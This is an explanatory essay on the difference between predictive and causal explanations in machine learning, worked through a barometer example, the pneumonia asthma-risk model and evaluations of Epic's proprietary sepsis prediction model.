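# Causal explanations from predictive models, and explanations hidden in proprietary code

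## What a causal explanation is, and three ways it can be missing

A predictive model is a rule that turns known facts about a case into a forecast or a score. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may soon get worse, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit. A computer usually learns the rule from records of past cases. Many of these models forecast well but give neither their users nor the people they score a way to find out why a particular forecast came out as it did, or why the predicted event happens. A causal explanation would name what causes the event. The main arguments for demanding one are that trust in a model is better founded when the model comes with a statement of the causal links it relies on, and that users of such a model can tell where its forecasts will hold.

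A model's features are the facts that go into it, such as a patient's age or the colour of one pixel in a photograph. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge describes the usual set-up, in which the model is a mathematical function that takes an object's features and returns a prediction, and training repeatedly adjusts the function's free parameters so that it performs better. Any adjustment that brings the predictions closer to the records will do, whether or not it reflects what causes the outcome.

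### Watching the needle and moving it

A household barometer can serve as a model with a single feature. Air pressure moves a needle, and the rule is that a falling needle means a storm is likely. In a made-up example, the owner records the needle's movement and any storms each day for 1,000 days. Then, for another 1,000 days, the owner tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to push the needle down by hand or pin it in place.

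| What happened to the needle | Days | Days with a storm | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fell by itself | 200 | 145 | 0.725 |
| It held steady by itself | 800 | 55 | 0.069 |
| The owner pushed it down | 500 | 100 | 0.200 |
| The owner pinned it in place | 500 | 100 | 0.200 |

A storm is about ten times as likely after a barometer's needle falls on its own as after it holds steady. This is an association, which means that the two things tend to occur together, whether or not either causes the other. A causal link from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. Pushing the needle doesn't change the weather, so there is no causal link from the needle to the storm. Low air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm.

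Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y given that someone has observed X. The computer scientist Judea Pearl added P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y given that someone has set X. In this notation, P(storm | needle falls) is 0.725, while P(storm | do(needle falls)) is 0.20, the overall rate of storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes Pearl's "do" as a kind of surgery. In a diagram with one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, setting the needle by hand erases the arrow into the needle and leaves the other in place.

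The arithmetic shows what the surgery changes. Say that pressure is low on 200 of every 1,000 days, and that a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of the rest. When the needle falls by itself, pressure is low nine times in ten:

P(storm | needle falls) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.725

When the owner pushes the needle, pressure is low only as often as usual, two times in ten:

P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.20

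The storm rates, 0.8 and 0.05, are the same in both lines. The lines differ in how much we can infer about the pressure from the needle, and we can infer nothing when somebody is holding it in place.

The coin toss matters too, because if the owner instead looked at the sky and pushed the needle down on dark mornings, low readings would still go with storms, and the needle would seem to cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another way to go wrong, in which an experimenter hands out a useless drug, patients recover because they expect to, and the drug seems to have cured them. A proper intervention therefore has to override whatever normally sets X, and it has to affect Y only through X, if at all. Critics have pointed out that this defines causes in terms of causes. It does, but the circularity is less serious than it sounds, because we can check that a coin toss has no other route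 to the weather without knowing whether the needle affects the weather.

Seeing and setting don't always come apart. If a pump's speed fixes the air pressure in a room and nothing else drives both, then a person who has only ever watched the pump can correctly predict what will happen on turning it up. The trouble is that the records alone may not show which situation one is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a compact example, in which U and V stand for everything unmeasured:

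Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V). The new equation fits the same measurements of X, Y and Z exactly as well as the original, but it makes a different causal claim. Raising Y by one unit raises Z by c in the original equation and has no effect on Z in the new one, where Y no longer appears. More measurements of the same kind won't show which causal claim is right. That requires an intervention or knowledge from another source.

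### Accuracy, and where it stops

One common grade for a model is its AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one stormy day and one calm day at random. The AUC is the chance that the model gave the stormy day the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. For the days when the owner only watched, the barometer's AUC is about 0.83. For the coin-toss days it is 0.5. (AUC grades ranking and nothing else: halve every probability in the table and it stays the same, even though the forecasts are now badly wrong.)

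Now the owner takes the barometer on a walking holiday and climbs a hill every morning. Air pressure drops with height, so every day the needle falls and the rule gives a 0.725 chance of a storm. If the weather is like that at home, storms come on one day in five. The AUC is back to 0.5 because every day gets the same score.

This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people use it on. A model's domain of application is the people, places, times and uses for which its predictions hold. An owner who has only the table has no reason to think that hills lie outside the domain, or that a new coat of paint on the barometer's case doesn't matter. An owner who knows that pressure moves the needle can work out both in advance. But in a country where low pressure brings fewer storms, the 0.8 in the arithmetic is wrong, and the arrows show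 only which number to measure again, not its new value.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The barometer's owner can fully explain the forecast by saying that the needle fell and that the rule assigns 0.725 to days when it falls. That explains why the model gave its output, but an explanation of the world would have to say why storms happen. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the same distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she says that "explanation" in machine learning normally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. The two are easy to confuse, and even a faithful account of a very accurate model may not explain the world.

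Which of the two people need depends on what they are doing. Boge argues that scientists ultimately want to understand the phenomenon, while doctors want to save lives and courts want to know who is responsible. Boge also describes a conference poll in which audience members imagined having cancer and chose between a human surgeon with a 15% death rate and a robot surgeon with a 2% death rate whose workings nobody knows. All but one chose the human. Some philosophers would call that a mistake, because extensive testing can justify relying on a method that nobody understands. Perhaps it can, as long as the method is used in conditions like those of the tests. The barometer had passed a 1,000-day test, but conditions on the hill were different.

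Explanations of a model can also be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers had often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their worst case, a judge reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score and believes it shows how the model produced the score.

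Asking people whether an explanation seems right tests only its plausibility. Watching whether it helps them isn't much better. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words in the text when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because highlighted punctuation alerts them to wrong answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system computed its answers. A better test is to delete the words that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Some methods fail such checks badly, producing the same explanation after someone replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones.

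Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. Six years later, researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), existing tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary by task and model.

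One way to avoid the problem is to build a model simple enough that its own form is the explanation. Rudin gives the example of a lending rule that refuses a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, or at least four bad past trades, or a recent missed payment and a high share of delinquent accounts. The rule might have hundreds of such conditions, but a refused applicant needs to see only the one that applied. The alternative is to train a model that nobody can read and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, often by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one.

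Rudin thinks the imitation can't be good enough for serious decisions. If it matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account one time in ten, and Rudin concludes that nobody can then trust either model. That conclusion seems too quick, because how much harm the wrong tenth does depends on whether the user can tell which tenth it is. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) press this point in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They compare post-hoc explanations to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but excellent for everyday engineering, and which engineers can use safely because they know where it breaks down. They complain that makers of post-hoc explanations rarely work out where theirs break down. The question of the domain of application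 therefore arises again, this time for the explanation.

Readable models need checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. For example, researchers treated attention, the part of a language model that weighs some words more heavily than others, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect what drives the output.

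### Secrecy, complexity and the missing cause

A user who asks why an event was likely may get no answer for any of three reasons: the owner keeps the model secret, the model is too complex to understand, or the model contains no causal link.

A proprietary model is one whose owner keeps its code, weights or formula secret. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas explain that a firm may do this because trade-secret protection requires it to deliberately restrict disclosure, or because it fears that people who know the rule will game it. Such secrecy isn't specific to machine learning, since a bank manager with a private rule of thumb is just as opaque. Rudin adds that a short formula is easy to reconstruct from outside, which gives the owner of a secret model a reason to make it complicated.

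Complexity can keep a reader from understanding a model even when they have all of it. Selbst and Barocas's minimum standard for understanding a model is that a person can work through it in their head, from the facts to the right output. This is easiest when the model has few features and each one moves the score steadily in one direction. It gets hard when the score rises and then falls as a feature grows, or jumps suddenly, or when dozens of features alter one another's effects.

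The barometer rule has neither problem, since it is public and a child could apply it, but it still contains no cause of storms. Rudin notes that the same is true of models that predict crime from age and past convictions: nobody building them assumes that they show how crimes come about, and the weight on a feature doesn't measure its causal effect. Several models with different weights may predict equally well.

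The best-known classification, from Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and the complexity of machine learning at scale. I left lack of training out of the reasons above because an owner or a court can fix it by hiring someone who can read code. Burrell's list doesn't include the absent causal link because Burrell was asking why people can't see how a model works, and in the barometer example they can.

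Selbst and Barocas extend Burrell's scheme with a category that comes closer, the "nonintuitive" model, whose rule is visible but fits no sensible story. They quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. But nonintuitive is different from non-causal, since the barometer rule feels natural and isn't causal, while careful experiments can find causes as strange as Ohm's fruit. Selbst and Barocas seem right to conclude that insisting on causal models won't guarantee intuitive ones. They seem wrong, though, to claim that the only advantage of causal models in such cases would be the more reliable predictions that come from being deterministic. Someone who knows the air pressure still gets only an 80% chance of a storm, but also knows to ignore the barometer needle on the hill.

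Publishing proprietary code removes only the secrecy, and sometimes only part of it at first. The social network X released the code behind its main feed in January 2026 but didn't add the working weights it gives to different signals until August. According to PPC Land, the documentation described a system with no hand-written features, in which a transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) learns from each user's history to predict what they will engage with. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that copying a link counts forty times as much as a like. Even with the code, a person can't work through the transformer's predictions in their head, and the published weight doesn't explain what makes people copy links.

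## A pneumonia model whose readable form exposed a dangerous rule

In the 1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospital beds are expensive and many patients can recover at home, so reliably identifying low-risk patients would have been useful. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model trained on the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested on another 4,352. The records came from 78 hospitals and gave 46 facts about each patient, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-rays. About 11% of the patients died.

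The researchers compared the models by having each one pick out the patients it rated safest, then counting how many of those patients had died. When a model picked about the safest 30%, fewer than 1.5% had died, and the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The models differed far more in size. One needed nine facts about a patient and ten learned numbers. The neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, used all 46 facts and about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues noted that it's hard to see what a trained network has learned, or to add medical knowledge that the data lack.

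The project is famous for a story that first appeared after the 1997 paper, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, wrote with new co-authors. It reports that one of the project's methods wrote its model as a list of if-then rules, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have sent home people who needed intensive care.

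The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. The team could have fixed that, for example by retraining the network without the asthma feature, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody knew about. Perhaps pregnant women also got more aggressive care, and the network had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. So the team chose logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change its sign.

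The amount of accuracy lost by that choice depends on the data. On one dataset, the network's AUC was 0.86 and logistic regression's was 0.77, a large gap. On the 14,199 patients of the 1997 study, Caruana and colleagues put the gap at about 0.02. Also using those patients, Cooper and colleagues looked only at errors among the safest ones and found no reliable difference between the two models.

### Adding up a patient's risk

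Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a kind of model that they hoped would be accurate and still easy to correct. Its formula is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g turns p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is a baseline that is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that converts one feature, such as age, into points of risk. Each fᵢⱼ adds points for a combination of two features and can be drawn as a heat map. The full model is called a GA2M, and removing the last sum, which covers the pairs, leaves a generalized additive model, or GAM. Logistic regression is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line.

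The computer builds each curve from many small decision trees. A tree splits one feature at a few values, say at age 67, and raises or lowers the score on each side to correct some of the remaining error. The sum of all the age trees is the age curve, which can bend or jump to fit the records. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the spread of the results to draw error bars. After fitting the single-feature curves, the method ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining error, and here it kept ten. Finally, it shifts every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, which means that deleting a curve doesn't raise or lower the forecasts on average.

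The age curve is flat at about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. The table below scores an 86-year-old with such a fever and a history of asthma, assuming all other terms are zero. Caruana and colleagues show the asthma score only as a graph, so the −0.30 in the table is a made-up value. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts a total into a probability.

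| Term | Points | Running total | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.847 | 30.0% |
| Asthma (stand-in) | −0.30 | −1.147 | 24.1% |

Any doctor would admit this patient, with or without the asthma points. The points matter more for a 40-year-old with no other risk factors, whose predicted probability of death is 7.8% without asthma and 5.9% with it. If the hospital treats everyone below 7% at home, it will send the 40-year-old home because of the asthma. Caruana and colleagues could fix the model by deleting the asthma graph or by redrawing it so that asthma adds risk.

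They compared five models on the same 4,352 test patients. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 |
| GAM | 0.8542 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 |

On these data, the readable model was no less accurate than the unreadable ones. The table includes no neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the old one at about 0.86, the same as the GA2M. I wouldn't put much weight on the models' exact order, because the gaps are small and only about 470 of the test patients died. Much of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression came from finer measurements. Logistic regression used age and other quantities grouped into bands that doctors had chosen, and the GA2M's score fell by about 0.01 when it used the same bands.

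### A true rule put to the wrong use

In Pearl's notation, the model estimates P(death | asthma) for patients who get the care that hospitals usually give them. A hospital deciding whether to send a patient home needs P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). The database couldn't provide that estimate because it included only hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues knew this and stated the necessary assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have given better data, but Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical because it would probably send some severely ill people home.

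The flaw was therefore in how people planned to use the model. Someone forecasting how many pneumonia patients will die in the same hospitals next winter, with the same care, should keep the asthma rule because it improves the forecast. For the same reason, testing on held-out records couldn't have exposed the flaw. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so removing the rule, which makes the model safer, should slightly lower its AUC.

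### What the graphs showed and what doctors added

The readable form revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. In the GA2M, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph has no data between 40 and 120, where nearly all healthy people are, because the database records both normal and missing heart rates as zero.

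But none of these graphs shows a cause. Intensive care isn't among the 46 features, so no curve could have revealed its effect. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma supplied that hypothesis, and these records can't test it. There is some reason to think it's incomplete. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared people who were all critically ill with severe sepsis, and those with stable asthma still had a 35% lower death rate over 28 days. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found 27% lower odds of death among hospitalised COVID-19 patients in Spain who had asthma. These are different diseases, and neither result shows that asthma protects anyone. If intensive care is only part of the explanation for pneumonia too, it still wouldn't be safe to send asthmatic patients home, but the score a doctor should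 draw in place of the deleted one would be affected.

Another weakness of the graphs is that an effect can be divided between overlapping features in different ways without changing the predictions. In the pneumonia data, one feature counts how many of ten diseases a patient has, and each of the ten, including asthma, is also a feature of its own. Adding 0.3 to the score of every disease and subtracting 0.3 from the count's score for each disease counted leaves every patient's total unchanged, and therefore the AUC too. But with the stand-in value of −0.30, the asthma score is now zero. A doctor who checks the asthma graph will find nothing wrong with it, and deleting it will change nothing, while the model sends the same asthmatic patients home as before. The effect is now in the count's graph, where having more diseases looks safer than it did.

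Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that the trade doesn't have to be exact. They took a simulated dataset from Kovács (2022) in which three features directly affect the outcome, and replaced one of the three with a feature that roughly predicts it. The model's typical error barely rose, from 0.528 to 0.539, but the new model attributed part of the outcome to a feature that had no direct effect. The problem may be smaller in real data. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) drew 100 sets of curves for a database of intensive-care patients, all from models within 1% of the best one's training score, and many of the curves had the same general shape, though some differed. Zhang and colleagues would give experts a range of equally good models instead of one, which seems right for the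 asthma case. A doctor who saw the asthma score vary between −0.3 and zero across those models would know not to rely on deleting one graph.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

If a hospital had used the asthma rule to send patients home, its accuracy checks might not have caught the mistake. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when such checks fail. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse once doctors act on its predictions, and self-fulfilling if its AUC then stays the same or rises, and a model can be both.

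In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with terminal cancer. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so it stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who benefited most lose it and die sooner, as the model predicted.

We can use made-up numbers to see what happens to the AUC. In the radiotherapy example, 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and 1,000 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 600 of the slow group and 400 of the fast group survive for six months, but only 200 of the fast group survive that long without it. In the pneumonia example, 1,000 patients have asthma and 1,000 don't. In hospital, 50 of the patients with asthma and 110 of those without it die, but 200 of the patients with asthma die if the hospital sends them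 home.

| Change in treatment | AUC before | AUC after | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours | 0.60 | 0.71 | 200 |
| Asthmatic pneumonia patients sent home | 0.60 | 0.41 | 150 |

The asthma rule would be harmful without being self-fulfilling. The model would rate asthmatic patients as safe, many of them would die at home, and its AUC would fall sharply. Someone would probably notice, but only after the deaths. In the radiotherapy case, the AUC rises instead.

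A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond to a warning and prevent the low blood pressure, the warning looks like a false alarm. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. In a calibrated model, for example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it, it hasn't changed anyone's treatment in a way that matters. The proofs cover only a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

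Retraining on new records can make a model's predictions worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a group of transplant patients, so they don't get the machine, and they die. The next version of the model is trained on those deaths and predicts a 0% chance for the group.

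Real hospitals have the same problem with missing outcomes. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 people in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered, in many cases because doctors withdrew life support first. Among the rest, two models had almost the same AUC, 0.882 and 0.884. For the 1,429, Shen and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with estimates from an earlier study, in which several experts had judged each patient's chances. One model's probabilities differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points and the other's by 5. The experts may be wrong, and the model that agreed with them gave much worse probabilities for patients with known outcomes. Even so, the AUCs did not reveal how widely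 the two models disagreed about the patients whose treatment was most in question.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that non-causal prediction models are useless at best and harmful at worst, because such models are meant to estimate a person's risk and don't have to show what would change it. That is a fair defence of a model that only forecasts, but not of the pneumonia model, whose purpose was to decide where to treat people. A better defence is that doctors can overrule a model, and many would surely have refused to send an asthmatic patient home. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can judge a model's effect on patients without specifying whether doctors follow its advice strictly or modify it.

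van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, and then compares how their patients do. Cooper and colleagues had suggested much the same for pneumonia in 1997. Another option is to build a model that predicts each patient's outcome separately under each treatment. Cooper and colleagues planned to try this too, with records from a different study that included people treated at home. Such records would still leave a difficulty, because doctors choose whom to send home partly on the basis of things they never write down.

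## The Epic sepsis model: a proprietary predictor tested by outsiders

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have relied on, warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Its formula belongs to a company, so outsiders could check the model only by testing its scores, whereas anyone who had the pneumonia model's graphs could inspect them for mistakes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths.

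Epic Systems sells the software in which hospitals keep patients' records. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic. The company built its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018. The model uses data already in customers' software. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

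The first version was a penalized logistic regression, the kind of model the pneumonia team chose but with the weights kept small so that chance patterns in the records count for less. Such a model can be quite readable, so the obstacle for outsiders was secrecy rather than complexity. Customers got a fact sheet that listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. But a hospital can't learn from an AUC alone which patients the developer counted as having sepsis or how late in their illness the model scored them, and both turned out to matter.

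### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan's hospital published a test of the model on 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The team counted a stay as sepsis if it met the US Centers for Disease Control's surveillance criteria, which require sustained antibiotic treatment together with failing organs. It also counted a stay if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis and, within six hours of one another, two signs of inflammation and one of organ damage. By this definition, 2,552 stays, or 7%, involved sepsis.

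The model's AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures. With the threshold at 6, it set off an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%, and it missed 1,709 cases. Its specificity, the share of stays without sepsis in which it gave no alert, was 83%. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert is most likely to help. About one in 38 stays with an alert involved such a patient.

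Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company suggested that a higher threshold would suit some users better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would then miss more. The AUC would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

The disagreement about what counts as sepsis was more serious. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis during the stay, but not when, so it's hard to tell whether the model predicted the sepsis or only flagged it after doctors knew. The definition may explain much of the gap,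 since Dutta and colleagues mention a 2023 study that also used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That study was done at a different hospital, though, so its patients may account for some of the difference.

### An input that records a doctor's suspicion

The first version of the model used antibiotics as a feature. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an antibiotic order does predict sepsis. But the order comes only after the infection has made the patient ill and a doctor has noticed. If the score rises because of the order, the doctor gets an alert about something they already suspected. As with the asthma rule, the feature looks like a fact about the patient but is partly a record of what doctors did.

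A made-up score shows how well such a feature can do in a test. The score is 1 if a doctor has ordered antibiotics and 0 if not. By the time sepsis officially begins, doctors have ordered antibiotics for 60% of the patients who get it, and they order them for 10% of everyone else. For a score with only two values, the AUC is:

AUC = (1 + 0.60 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.75

This AUC is almost at the bottom of the range on Epic's fact sheet, even though the score contains only doctors' judgement. If the test uses only scores from before the first order, every patient has a score of 0 and the AUC is 0.5.

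Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested the real model this way in 2024. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that it did no better than a coin toss when it had only the data from before patients received tests or treatment. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The method of counting may explain part of the fall. If a test uses the highest score from each stay, cutting off the records of patients with sepsis early leaves fewer scores that could be high. So the fall doesn't measure exactly how much the model depended on doctors' orders. Still, Kamran and colleagues found no sign that it could pick out patients whom doctors hadn't yet started to investigate.

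They could do this without Epic's code, using only the scores and the times of doctors' orders. This gives some support to the view that testing can replace explanation. But someone had to think of the causal explanation first, because the ordinary test did not show which scores to leave out.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to interpret. It also defined sepsis by clinical criteria called Sepsis-3 and let each hospital retrain the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that these changes addressed earlier concerns about the method, including the use of antibiotics as an input. Yet Dutta and colleagues list medication, procedures and nurses'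 assessments among the new version's inputs, so its predictions may still reflect what staff already suspect. Dutta and colleagues add that full details of how Epic developed it are available to Epic's customers.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 stays at four health systems that had each retrained it. For the table below, they set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The third column of figures uses only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (used to judge how severe sepsis is).

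| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUC | AUC before doctors acted | Specificity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 96% | 20% |

The new version clearly beat the old one, whose AUC at the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its performance also dropped only slightly when the test excluded scores that came after doctors acted. That is good evidence that Epic reduced the problem. It isn't conclusive, because Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so the results leave out sepsis that nobody treated. The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made a patient count as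 a sepsis case. However, Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't changed from earlier years.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that second difficulty by running the model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing doctors the scores. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it didn't fall when they kept only the scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate test, most likely because the restricted test compared a smaller and sicker group of patients, who are harder to tell apart. A measure of how often the model's alerts are correct rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38, which makes it less likely that the AUC fell because the model still depends on doctors' suspicions.

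The choice of patients also affects the AUC. In Massachusetts, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and most of these patients were easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counted once over the whole stay, but 0.62 when every prediction counted separately. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. A nurse looking at a score has only that one prediction to go on and can't know whether the patient's score will later rise.

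None of these studies measured whether the second version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests a benefit from the first version. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert. They don't put much weight on it, because the study identified sepsis by billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may diagnose more mild cases.

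### What a hospital needs to know

Even an accurate description of the model's performance at one hospital can mislead another. The share of correct alerts depends on three numbers:

correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table below applies the first version's 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity to two hospitals with 10,000 stays each. Prevalence is the share of stays with sepsis.

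| | 7% prevalence | 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 700 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 231 | 99 |
| False alarms | 1,581 | 1,649 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 6% |

Even if the model's AUC were the same at both hospitals, staff at the second would respond to nearly as many alerts as staff at the first but find fewer than half as many cases.

A hospital that knows its own prevalence can do this calculation before switching the model on, but the answer is reliable only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often don't. Applying the second version's Michigan results to MetroHealth's 1.8% prevalence gives an estimate that about 6% of alerts would be correct. In fact, 20% were, because at MetroHealth the model was much better at recognising patients without sepsis. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital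 factors* reported that the first version performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

So a hospital needs its own prevalence, the developer's definition of sepsis, and the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it plans to use. It also needs to know about gaps in coverage. For example, Epic advises against relying on the second version during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis already met the criteria by then, so the test left them out. A hospital can learn all of this from the developer's documents and a silent trial on its own patients, without an explanation of why the model works.

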